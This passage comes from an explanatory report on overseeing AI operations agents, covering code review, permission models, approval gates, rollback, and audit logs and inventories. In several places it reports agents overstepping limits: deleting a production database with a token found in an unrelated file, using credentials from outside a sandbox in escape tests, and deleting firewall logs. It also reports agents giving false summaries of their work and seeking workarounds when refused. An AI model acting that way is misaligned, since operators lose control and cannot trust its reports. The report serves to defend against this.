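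Changes to build files, which control how software is compiled and packaged, are closer to operations work. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that developers merged 61.4% of 387 agent-written pull requests that included such changes. Most were merged immediately after the automated checks passed, without further edits from human reviewers. This timing suggests that many reviewers relied heavily on the checks, though they may have found nothing to correct.

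Reading the diff may also be a poor use of a reviewer's time. One engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that review had mattered when the reviewer tested a change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values. The other found a test that failed in three of five local runs even though the automated checks had passed. That engineer also approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

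### Defects in merged agent code

Weak review matters most if the code has faults that a reviewer would have caught. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) ran automated checks before and after about 302,600 changes by AI coding assistants in 6,299 repositories. Of the AI-introduced problems that the study could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. These problems range from untidy code to security flaws, so the figure doesn't measure how often the code fails in production.

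*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined bug fixes written by agents and found that faster merging and higher acceptance rates weren't consistently followed by better code quality. Bugs were less common than other problems but were often severe.

It is much less clear whether agents' code is worse than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests to see how soon someone modified them. An early modification can mean that a line was faulty or that the feature grew. Lines from agents working under close human direction, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than lines written by humans.

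The result for Devin, which works more independently and can start work in response to events, depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. When the researchers accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same repository, this was true in only three analyses, no more than would be expected by chance. Rahman and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which agents' code needed more corrective changes than human code, but they found that this result depends on how researchers classify the changes.

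The survival of lines of code and the results of automated checks do not measure outages, and none of these studies randomly assigned changes to careful or careless review. The studies show that faults get through, but not how many a careful reviewer would have stopped.

### When skipping review may be safer

Waiting for approval can also prolong an outage. If the library's renewal page fails at 2 a.m. and the engineer takes 30 minutes to wake up, log in and approve a rollback, members can't renew their loans during that time, even if the agent identified the right fix immediately. Roy Illsley, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that companies will eventually want to remove people from the loop because "they're actually slowing down everything". He was talking about very large data centers, which handle far more work than the library does.

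Boris Tane wants agents to respond first to every alarm and to call a person only when they can't solve the problem, and he has started a company based on this idea. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, answers that this means automating a control system with what may be the most complex software people have ever built. Agents are even harder to predict than fixed automation, which can already fail in surprising ways. The Pragmatic Engineer traces a major AWS outage to interference among three copies of a program that manages network addresses.

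Human review doesn't prevent all outages either, as Meta's record shows, and a small change can do great damage without any AI agent. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, changed some database permissions, which doubled the size of a file it sends to all its machines. The file exceeded a limit in the software, which then failed across the network, according to Cloudflare's account as quoted by Willison.

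The case for acting without approval is strongest when a mistake is cheap to undo. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 45% of the time, advice saved 8 minutes per incident, while acting alone lost 15, because a wrong action added an hour. If operators limit the agent to actions whose mistakes cost only five minutes, such as adding a server and removing it again, the result changes:

acting alone = 0.45 × 40 − 0.55 × 5 ≈ 15 minutes saved per incident

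With these numbers, letting the agent act alone is better than having it advise, as long as a wrong action loses less than about 18 minutes. The agent is no more accurate than before, so the improvement comes entirely from restricting what it may do.

An action has to be reversible when done the way the agent does it. PocketOS could have undone the deletion if someone had made it in Railway's control panel. Restarting the library's renewal service was harmless in March but lost the loan queue in June. Small changes can also add up, as when a cost agent removes a little spare capacity every week.

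A randomized trial could show whether human review of low-risk changes is worth the delay. An agent would rate the risk of each change, and software would randomly send the low-risk ones either to a human reviewer or straight to deployment. The team would compare the two groups on outages, rollbacks, minutes of disruption for users, hours spent on review, and any harm caused by waiting. People who didn't know which group a change belonged to should decide whether it caused an outage.

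Such a trial needs many changes because outages are rare. Suppose 0.2% of reviewed changes cause an outage, as at Meta, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 0.4%. The team would need about 11,700 changes in each group, or 23,400 in total. At 60 proposals a day, the trial would take 390 days, and longer if low-risk changes cause fewer outages than average. A company with as many changes as Meta could finish in days or weeks.

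For direct actions, a company could randomly assign incidents to review mode or autonomous mode, allow the same short list of reversible remedies in both, and compare the total disruption to users. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

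## Permissions, approval gates and rollback

Letting an agent act without approval is worthwhile only if something limits it to actions that are easy to undo. Vendors and researchers have built several safeguards for this purpose. The easiest way to compare them is to follow one configuration change through each.

Suppose the library's reminder emails go out on a Sunday evening and the renewal page slows down. The renewal service runs in two copies. Each copy may hold 20 database connections open, and all 40 are busy, so further requests have to wait. The agent proposes raising the limit to 40 connections per copy. The database accepts at most 100 connections altogether, and the library's other pages use about 10 of them on a Sunday evening but 35 on a Monday morning:

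Sunday evening = 2 × 40 + 10 = 90

Monday morning = 2 × 40 + 35 = 115

The change fixes the slow page on Sunday. But if many members are still renewing on Monday, the database will reject some connections, and the login and search pages may fail too.

### Permissions and run modes on Azure

Azure SRE Agent controls this change in two separate ways. Permissions determine whether the agent can access the renewal service at all, and run modes determine whether it must ask for approval first. According to Microsoft, the agent must satisfy both before it can act.

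The permissions belong to the agent's own identity, an account that Azure creates along with it. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels. At the Reader level, the agent can look at resources and logs. At the Privileged level, it can also change resources in the groups its operator has assigned to it. For the library's change, the levels and modes combine like this:

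| Agent's level | Run mode | What happens to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Review | The agent waits for approval, then uses its own identity |
| Privileged | Autonomous | The agent makes the change and reports it afterwards |
| Reader | Review or autonomous | The agent asks an administrator to lend her credentials |

New agents are read-only by default, but incident plans are autonomous by default, and an operator could easily miss how these settings interact. While the agent can only read, it must ask before every change to a server, so the plan's mode hardly matters. Once the operator grants write access, the same plan starts changing production without asking. An operator should therefore check the mode of every plan before granting write access. Microsoft itself recommends review mode for production incidents, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks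 before switching only the consistently approved kinds to autonomous mode.

Some limits apply in both modes. According to Microsoft, the agent never runs delete or remove commands, or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. It also can't modify a resource that has a read-only lock. The library could lock its database this way, but the lock wouldn't stop the proposed change, an ordinary update to the renewal service that harms the database only indirectly. A ban on delete commands also doesn't stop updates that destroy data, such as one that shortens how long the system keeps backups.

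Even a Reader agent can change some things, because every agent gets a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the billing unit that contains the resource groups. The library's agent would therefore have permission to close Monday's alarm even if it had no permission to change a server.

### Borrowing an administrator's credentials

When a Reader agent tries to raise the connection limit, Azure returns an authorization error. The agent then shows a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action". If an administrator presses it, the system reruns the command with her credentials, and the agent then goes back to its own identity. Only the agent's administrators can do this, and only with a work or school account. The command still fails if the administrator's permissions don't cover it.

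This suits a service that rarely needs changes, because the agent has no write access between changes. It is less useful at night, since even an autonomous agent has to wait until an administrator is awake.

The two buttons also carry different risks. "Approve action" lets the agent act only within its own role, whereas "Grant permissions" runs the command with the administrator's role, which is probably much broader. The message names an area of Azure's interface, such as `management.azure.com`, which covers far more than one service, so she has to judge the risk from the command. Microsoft's examples of commands the agent can run include creating a role assignment. If she grants permissions for such a command, the agent can use her credentials for that command only, but the new role assignment remains in place afterwards.

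### AWS's directed actions and mitigation plans

AWS uses separate roles for investigating and for making changes. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The elevated role for making changes is optional for each account, and changes are off by default, so an operator has to register the role and then enable the feature.

*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes how the agent then asks for approval of a particular operation. Once the operator approves it, AWS issues temporary credentials with a *session policy*, which further limits them to that operation and its target. The agent can then do only what both the role and the session policy allow. If the library's engineer approved a new connection limit, for example, the agent couldn't use those credentials to open a firewall port.

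AWS also maintains a list of supported operations, and the agent can build session policies only from those. Takayama tested this with two of AWS's demonstration faults. In one, a missing network route cut off an application. The agent asked for approval, restored the route, and the application recovered. In the other, Takayama had deleted a firewall rule that let the application reach its database. The agent found the cause and correctly planned to restore the rule, but the system blocked the repair because that operation wasn't on the list, even though the role allowed it. Two demonstrations are little evidence of the agent's reliability.

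AWS's agent refuses some operations even with approval. It won't delete resources or change permissions boundaries, which limit what a role can do. It also won't hand a role to another service, such as by starting a server that has its own permissions, because the agent could then act through that server.

These refusals matter because the ready-made elevated role is very broad. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* allows every action on every resource except those in nine families of services for identities, accounts and credentials, and it allows a few read operations even in those. Secrets Manager, where AWS customers store passwords, is not among the nine. The session policies may never include it, but the role would permit the agent to read those passwords. Because the role is defined by exceptions, it also expands whenever AWS adds a service. Takayama notes that customers can write a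 narrower role instead. The library should do this so that the session policy is not the only thing protecting the rest of the account from a mistaken approval.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). In the AWS Cost Explorer outage, the agent had an engineer's permissions, and those were too broad. A background agent started by an alarm isn't working for any particular employee, so its operators have to base its permissions on the task.

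*Mitigation plans* also specify the order of steps and how to reverse them. For each step, AWS shows the operator the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps before she approves. The agent checks that the action is safe to apply, carries it out, and then confirms that the problem is gone. In the library's case, a plan could raise the limit on one copy of the service first and on the second copy a few minutes later. If the second stage caused errors, the engineer could reverse it and keep the first. On Sunday evening, however, the total would go from 50 connections to 70 and then to 90, and both stages would pass. Staging a change catches faults that appear between the stages, but this fault would not appear until the next morning.

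### Credentials within reach

All of these permissions apply to an identity, so an agent that finds another identity's password or token can act with that identity's permissions instead. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found in an unrelated file, so no limit on its own role would have stopped it.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

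Newer models are evidently less likely to do this, but an operator can also remove the opportunity. Blocking Key Vault commands, as Microsoft does, protects passwords in that store but not copies pasted into a configuration file, a log or a chat message. Before giving the agent read access to a repository, the library's engineers should search it for tokens and replace any they find, because an agent that can read a production token could use it to make changes in production.

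### Approvals that hide consequences

The engineer who reviews the library's change might see "connection limit: 20 to 40, both copies" and a command that restores the old value. This describes the operation precisely but omits the database's limit of 100 and Monday's traffic. Even an attentive reviewer who isn't tired from reviewing hundreds of requests could approve it. She would be far more likely to refuse if the request also showed the total of 115.

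An approval can come too late to be useful. If an agent asks at 8 p.m. to make a change for a rush of renewals and the engineer approves it at 7 a.m., the rush is over and the change brings only risk. Approval requests should therefore expire, as old alarms should.

Some actions don't go through the approval gate. In Azure SRE Agent's review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and posts to Microsoft Teams without approval unless the operator adds separate controls. An operator who has chosen review mode may therefore overestimate her control over these messages.

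AWS's cost agent handles approval differently when nobody is present. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, it asks before opening a Jira ticket if the request came from a chat. It doesn't ask in scheduled and event-based runs, because the operator authorized those tickets when she set up the automation. She approved a kind of action, possibly months earlier, without seeing any of the tickets. That is acceptable for tickets, but the same arrangement for connection limits would allow Sunday's change.

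Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says in Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* that an agent refused without a reason tends to look for another way to reach the same goal, and that explaining the reason improves results. If the library's engineer only presses Deny, the agent may propose a third copy of the service, which would bring Monday's total to 95 connections, close to the database's limit of 100. If she explains the limit, the agent might find a safer fix.

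### Writes declared in advance

GitHub's agentic workflows avoid asking for approval during a run by limiting the agent's outputs beforehand, a mechanism GitHub calls Safe Outputs. The workflow file gives the agent read access and lists what it may produce. In GitHub's example, a daily reporting agent has `permissions: read` and one permitted output, `create-issue`, with a fixed prefix for the title. This mechanism won't let the agent open a pull request or edit a file, even if the model decides to or a stranger's text persuades it to.

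If the library kept its connection limit in the repository, it could allow the agent to produce only a pull request. The agent would propose changing the limit from 20 to 40, and a colleague or an automated test would have to accept the change before it reached production. GitHub says that agents don't merge code in this design.

Restricting the type of output doesn't check its contents. The pull request could still contain the harmful number, and its safety would depend on how carefully someone reviewed it. A list of permitted outputs also can't control other routes out of the agent's environment. Cline's issue agent already had narrow GitHub permissions, but the dangerous route ran through stored files that it shared with the release process.

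### Separating the proposal from the change

Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026) describes a survey of operations agents that recommends a *propose-commit split*. The model may investigate and draft a change, but it can't write to production. A separate gate outside the model's control applies or rejects the draft. The gate checks the draft against written policies and conditions that must always hold, refers changes with a large blast radius to a person, and releases the change in stages, with a rollback ready.

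The library's problem is well suited to such a gate. An ordinary script could add up the connection limits of all services and reject any change that would bring the total above 100. The check wouldn't depend on the agent's reasons for the change, and its result would be the same at any hour. But the engineers would have to think of the rule first and keep its numbers current.

In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a product for writing and enforcing such rules. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Greenlight drafts rules from a company's procedures and runbooks, translates them into mathematical form and checks the agent's actions against them by logical proof. A proof can establish that an action obeys a rule, but not that the rule is right or complete. If the library's runbooks omit the limit of 100, Greenlight may not check for it.

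*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the split into the agent itself. A planner called the Observer decides what to do but can't run commands. A Probe runs read-only commands, such as those that fetch logs. An Executor makes changes, but only with commands from an approved list, and it can check the system once more first. A fourth component shortens the output of these commands, and the Observer receives only the shortened version. In the library, the Probe could look up the database's limit, but the Observer wouldn't receive it if the shortened version left it out.

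The researchers tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a set of 86 tasks in three demonstration applications on live Kubernetes systems. The tasks cover noticing a fault, locating it, explaining it and, in 13 cases, repairing it. The table gives the results for a single attempt at each task.

| Model | Agent design | Repair tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | The benchmark's simple agent | 1 of 13 | 14.7% |
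| GPT-4o-mini | Stratus | 3 of 13 | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AOI | 7 of 13 | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The benchmark's simple agent | 10 of 13 | 57.0% |

With the same model, AOI did better than both other designs, so separating reading from writing doesn't have to make an agent less capable. Yang, Chen and colleagues credit the separation with much of the gain, because the agent has to collect evidence before it changes anything. But AOI also differs from the other designs in its memory and summaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation. The best repair score came from a stronger model without the separation.

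AOI's headline result, 66.3% with a small open-weight model, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The average for a single attempt was 38.6%, which is the relevant figure because an operator can't reset production after four failed repairs. A gate is mainly meant to prevent harmful commands, but all of these scores count only solved tasks.

### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

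Stratus, the research agent with the highest repair rate in Clark and colleagues' test, is designed to recover from bad changes. Under its rule, called *transactional no-regression*, a failed repair must not leave the system in a worse state than before, so the agent undoes it and can then try something else. A transaction is a group of steps that either succeeds as a whole or leaves no trace, like a bank transfer that debits one account only if it credits the other. Balasubramanian compares the rule's role to that of a rollback mechanism.

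Suppose 4% of the library's renewals are failing when the agent raises the limit. If 9% fail afterwards, the agent restores the old limit and the failure rate returns to 4%. The rule makes experimenting safer, which probably helps explain Stratus's high repair rate.

The promise holds only if the undo restores the earlier state, nobody else changes the same settings in the meantime, and the agent measures the right thing at the right time. On Sunday evening, the library's failure rate would fall after the change, so Stratus would keep the change. A brief, unrelated disturbance could instead make the agent undo a good repair. The rule also covers only the state at the end of an attempt, so members whose renewals fail while the agent is experimenting are still affected.

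Yang, Chen and colleagues report that in their tests Stratus sometimes attempted repairs too early and corrupted the system's state. They were comparing Stratus with their own design, but if they are right, either the undo was incomplete or the agent's measure of whether the system had got worse missed the damage. Stratus did better in Clark and colleagues' newer test, which used a stronger model, than on AIOpsLab, where it succeeded at 3 of 13 repairs.

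### Trying the change in a copy

Another approach is to test a change before it reaches production. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system in which a language model proposes remedies and a simulator tries each one in a simplified copy of the real system. In this copy, stand-ins for the real services replay the last five minutes of telemetry. The simulator then follows each remedy's effects from service to service for 60 simulated seconds.

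From this trial, GuardedAct calculates a blast radius, *B*. For every service within three steps of the target, it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the fraction of the simulated minute during which the service was noticeably slower or failing more often, and adds up the results. It then calculates how confident it is that it could reverse the action:

rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

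*B*max is the largest blast radius among the remedies proposed for the same incident, and *r* is a fixed score for how easy that type of action is to undo. The researchers set *r* at 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct acts alone if the confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

Suppose the library's agent proposes restarting the renewal service, with a blast radius of 0.2, and the worst alternative has a blast radius of 0.5:

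rollback confidence = 1 − (0.2 ÷ 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.64

The restart goes ahead. If it were the only proposal, *B*max would also be 0.2, its confidence would be 0.10, and it would go to a person. The gate therefore measures how dangerous an action is relative to its alternatives, not in absolute terms. By this formula, restoring an earlier configuration has a confidence of at least 0.90 whatever its blast radius, so it never goes to a person at the recommended thresholds of 0.55 to 0.70.

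Cai and colleagues injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times into a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They measured collateral damage as the percentage of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Collateral damage | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Same model, limited to five types of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
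| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Limiting the model to five types of action accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage, and this limit is much simpler to build than a simulated copy. The simulation and the gate reduced damage further but added about eight seconds per action. Recovery took 61 seconds on average, even though 35% of actions went to a person. A real engineer would rarely answer that fast, so the recovery times are probably too optimistic for a library whose engineers are asleep.

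The copy is also a less demanding test than production. The researchers acknowledge that replayed telemetry can't reproduce everything a live system does and that the dependency map may be incomplete. In the library's case, a replay of Sunday's last five minutes would contain Sunday's 10 other connections instead of Monday's 35, and a stand-in for the database might accept any number of connections. An action on the wrong service can also look harmless in the copy and go ahead. GuardedAct couldn't have proposed the library's change, since its five types of action include restoring a configuration but not choosing a new value.

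### Deciding whether to act at all

The slow page on Sunday may need no repair. The rush after the reminder emails will probably be over in an hour or two, and an hour of slow renewals does less harm than a failed login page on Monday. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) starts from this kind of case. In its formulation, the agent can choose a repair, call a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing.

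The agent's objective has two parts:

- maximize the expected total reward, where a resolved incident counts +1, a partial fix or a call to a person counts 0, and a failed or harmful action counts −κ
- keep the expected total of *false remediations*, meaning repairs that fail or make the incident worse, at or below a limit ε

κ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty, and later steps count somewhat less than earlier ones. If there were only a penalty, an agent could accept many harmful repairs as long as it made up for them with successful ones. The separate limit is meant to prevent this, and the operator chooses it.

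Before each action, the system also checks three risks: how far the action's effects could spread (its blast radius), how hard it would be to reverse, and how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. If any risk exceeds its threshold, the system rejects the action. In the paper's example, restarting a database and clearing a cache are repairs with the same 70% chance of success, so a single score for expected success would rate them equally. But restarting the database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache.

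Dai and colleagues tested this on a demonstration train-booking system with 41 services and 11 kinds of fault. They set ε to 10%.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Risk-constrained agent | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The risk-constrained agent's false remediation rate was 39% lower than the runbook's, but the runbook never called a person, and the resolved incidents include those that a person resolved. A fairer comparison is with other learned methods that called a person at about the same rate, 34%. The risk-constrained agent had 11.4% false remediations and the others had between 13.8% and 14.8%, a smaller but still useful difference.

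The agent also exceeded its limit, reaching 11.2% with ε at 10% and 7.8% with ε at 5%. The researchers say their method gives no formal guarantee, because it assumes that the training records cover the situations the agent will meet. Those records came from a simulated operator, not from a company's engineers. An operator who needs a rate below 10% would have to set the limit lower and measure the result.

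The agent calls people less often when they are busy, which could be risky in practice. In the busiest conditions reported, it passed only 2.8% of decisions to them. This protects the engineers' attention, but people are often busy because several faults have occurred at once, which is when agents have had the most trouble with repairs. The library's engineers might prefer an agent that acts less often under load, rather than more often.

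The catalogue of 12 repairs is also fixed. Dai and colleagues say that adding actions that take a chosen value, such as scaling by a specific amount, would need a different design. Raising a limit from 20 to 40 is an action of this kind.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Suppose the library's change passes every barrier, and the database starts refusing connections at 9 a.m. on Monday. Restoring the limit to 20 takes seconds and ends the refusals. This is among the easiest changes an agent might make to reverse, but even this rollback can go wrong once other people have reacted.

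For instance, an engineer who doesn't know about the agent's change might remove one copy of the renewal service at 9:10 to relieve the database. The remaining copy has 40 connections, as many as the two copies had originally, and everything works. At 9:30 the agent notices its change and rolls it back. The service now has 20 connections, half of what it had before Sunday, and the renewal page is slower than it was at the start. The agent restored its setting correctly, but that setting had worked when two copies were running. Before rolling back, the agent should check whether anything else has changed since it made its change, and leave the decision to a person if so.

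A rollback also doesn't restore lost data. If a restart erases the members' loan queue, starting the old version leaves the queue empty. Recovering it requires a copy made before the restart, such as a snapshot.

Rollback can't fix a leaked secret, because a copy remains outside the system. Suppose the agent turns on detailed logging to investigate the slow page, and the logs send members' login tokens to an outside monitoring company. Turning the logging off stops the leak but doesn't remove the tokens already sent. The engineers have to cancel every exposed token, as Cline tried to do after its breach, because any they miss could still give an attacker access.

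Messages and purchases involve people outside the system, so restoring the configuration doesn't undo them. If a faulty change makes the library email 3,000 members to say their books are overdue, the engineers can send a correction, but some members will already have driven to the library. A one-year spending commitment also stays in force.

An agent can also take such an action twice. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) lists repeated external actions and partly applied changes among the failures that can leave a service looking healthy. If the agent's connection breaks just after it orders a server, it may get no confirmation, and trying again could buy a second one. A unique order number that the seller recognizes prevents this, just as a deduplication key prevents a second run.

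Rollback is especially risky when a change was only partly applied, because the agent may reverse steps that never happened or miss one that did. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* notes that one release may contain several related changes, and recommends a recovery plan that can handle the failure of any of them. Teams also need to rehearse the plan. Even in Cai and colleagues' small test system, where GuardedAct had checked in advance that rollback was feasible, 10% of rollbacks failed. According to Help Net Security, most current benchmarks for operations agents don't report how complete a rollback was.

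When an action can't be reversed, a delay is often the best substitute for rollback. The library could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that an engineer can still cancel them. Railway's waiting period for deletions serves the same purpose. The library could also have the agent do everything reversible first and check the result before it sends a message or places an order.

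## Records, ownership and stopping the agent

Operators usually set an agent's permissions and approval gates in its first weeks. A year later, the team may have changed and the agent may have run a thousand times. Someone will then need to know what it did on a particular night, who is responsible for it, or how to switch it off.

### An inventory entry for one agent

An *inventory* lists every agent that an organization runs. The entry for the library's incident agent might look like this:

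| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer who configured it, by name, with her colleague as deputy |
| Purpose | Find the cause of slow or failing pages and propose a fix |
| Triggers | New high-priority incidents, and an hourly script that looks for missed ones |
| Identity | Its own role, which no person or other agent uses |
| Permissions | Reads logs, settings and code, may add one renewal server and remove it again, and asks before any other change |
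| Memory | Reads and writes its own store, and reads the team's standing notes |
| Spending limit | $200 a month, or about 100 runs at $2 |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, with a warning to both engineers 30 days earlier |

If nobody renews the entry by the expiry date, the agent should lose its permission to make changes but keep investigating. Switching it off completely could leave alarms unanswered.

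An inventory is useful only if it matches what is running. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents and regularly comparing it with the live ones. The library could do this with a monthly script that lists every active agent, trigger and role. The script might find an agent nobody registered, or a role with more permissions than its entry shows. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, call these problems shadow agents and permission creep.

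The agencies also want systems to deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. This is safer, but a clerical error in the registry could then lock out the incident agent during an outage.

The inventory could be kept in the same repository as the agent's instructions. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends versioning an agent's prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions, and requiring a documented reason and sign-off for production changes. A pull request that widens the agent's permissions could then also update the agent's inventory entry.

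### When the owner leaves

Suppose the owner takes another job in January. She had connected the agent to GitHub with her personal access token, an option that AWS added in September 2026. When the library closes her account, the agent can no longer read the code. It still receives alarms and posts diagnoses, but it works only from logs and settings, so it may miss a faulty query in the latest change. If the library keeps her account open so that the agent can read the code, a former employee still has access to it too.

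An agent with its own identity would keep its access, but its approval requests and spending warnings might go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Its instructions would also go out of date. Her colleague may find a rule against restarting the renewal service, not know why she wrote it, and be afraid to remove it.

The owner should go through the entry with her successor before she leaves, and the successor should start a run and stop it to confirm he has the necessary access. Naming only a team as owner is risky because each member can assume somebody else is checking.

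### What a log must hold

On the Monday after the library's agent raised the connection limit, the database starts refusing connections. The engineer who approved the change is on holiday, so her colleague has to work out from the records why the limit is 40.

| Part of the record | Example from Sunday's run | What he couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The original alarm message and its arrival time | Whether the alarm was late or a duplicate |
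| Versions | The model, the instructions and each memory note that the agent opened | Whether the agent would do the same today |
| Tool calls | Every call, with its inputs and full output | Whether the agent ever looked up the database's limit of 100 |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and the exact text she saw | Whether she knew about Monday's expected total |
| Effects | Old and new values on each copy, and the failure rate afterwards | What to restore, and whether the change had helped |

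The system's logs would show that the limit changed, but to find out why the agent changed it, he also needs to know what the model had read by then. Telukunta and colleagues call this reconstructing the agent's "cognitive context".

The agent's summary might read "Raised the connection limit from 20 to 40, and the renewal page recovered." That is accurate but omits that the agent never checked the database's limit. Summaries can also be false, as Li and colleagues found when an agent judged its own deployments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend independent monitoring that compares agents' reports with system logs. For the library, a script could compare the actions the agent reports with the cloud provider's audit log and alert an engineer if an action appears in only one of them.

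AWS keeps two records that make this comparison possible. Its agent's journal contains every reasoning step and action, and CloudTrail, the audit log for AWS accounts, records calls to the agent's service. According to AWS, agents can't modify journal entries after recording them, so an attacker's planted text can't make an agent hide an earlier action. But the reasoning in the journal is text the model wrote, and it may not give the real cause of an action.

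Agents also shouldn't be able to delete other systems' logs. In an example from the joint guidance, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve every request to delete them.

Full records are long and repetitive, and they can contain personal data. AWS's agent doesn't filter personal information out of its summaries, so the library's records could show who borrowed what. One reasonable compromise is to delete full tool outputs after some months and keep triggers, approvals and effects for years.

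### An identity separate from the engineer's

If the agent works through an engineer's account, the audit log shows her name next to everything the agent does. Bashi AI had this problem with its approvals. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids this and also lets the team cut it off during an outage without locking out the engineer who has to restore service.

The record should also connect the agent to a person. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project at NIST, the US standards institute. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it. AWS does part of this for directed actions, since CloudTrail attributes each one to the operator who approved it. When an alarm starts a run in autonomous mode, nobody approves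 the action, so the record should name the person who configured the trigger.

Two agents shouldn't share an identity. If the library's incident agent and cost agent use the same key, the log can't show which of them removed a server, and revoking the key stops both. An attacker who steals the key can also act under a trusted name, and the log entries will look legitimate.

NIST's paper is a draft with many open questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to make the agent's logs tamper-proof. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk in November. Operators can already give each agent its own role, but different vendors' products may not record delegation in the same way.

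### Reviewing a sample of past runs

Most teams can't read every record, so they must choose which runs to check. In October 2026, AWS introduced Reviews, which rate a completed investigation as helpful or not helpful and give a result for each criterion. On 16 November, it added automatic Reviews of a sample of investigations. During the preview, operators can set the sampling rate to a whole number from 1 to 10, presumably a percentage, and AWS plans to allow higher rates later.

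Suppose the library's agent has completed 1,000 runs, ten of them (1%) have the same serious fault, and software picks 5% of all runs at random for review. Each faulty run has a 95% chance of escaping:

chance that all ten escape = 0.95^10 ≈ 60%

At a sampling rate of 10%, the chance of reviewing no faulty runs is still 35%, and at 1% it is 90%. The library would have to review about 26% of its runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run. These figures also assume that a reviewer always recognizes the fault. If she recognizes it in only half of the faulty runs she reviews, the chance that it goes unnoticed at a 5% sampling rate is 78%.

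Random samples are much better at finding common problems. If a fifth of the agent's investigations were poor, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include some of them. For rare and serious faults, selecting runs by what the agent did makes more sense. If only 40 of the 1,000 runs changed anything in production, an engineer could review all 40 with less work than a random sample of 50. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest prioritising high-risk incidents, including cases where a guardrail stopped the agent or a person refused an action. A small random sample of the remaining runs would still be worthwhile, because even a read-only investigation can save a wrong cause in the agent's memory.

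Even a complete review can miss some problems. A missed alarm leaves no run to check, and a gradual loss of spare capacity may not stand out in any single run. A review straight after a run can also rate a convincing diagnosis as helpful before anyone discovers it was wrong. AWS lets operators record whether an investigation was accurate, so the library could wait a few weeks and compare the automatic ratings with what its engineers found.

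### Replaying old investigations

AWS also introduced investigation replay on 16 November, with a page for comparing the results. After a failed investigation, a team could change the agent's instructions and replay the investigation to check whether the agent now finds the cause.

A single successful replay is weak evidence that the change worked. According to the joint guidance, agents can act differently even when their prompts look identical. If an agent finds the cause of a certain incident 60% of the time, a replay of a failed attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding even with the old instructions. Three successes in a row would happen about 22% of the time. The library should replay several incidents a few times each, with both the old and the new instructions.

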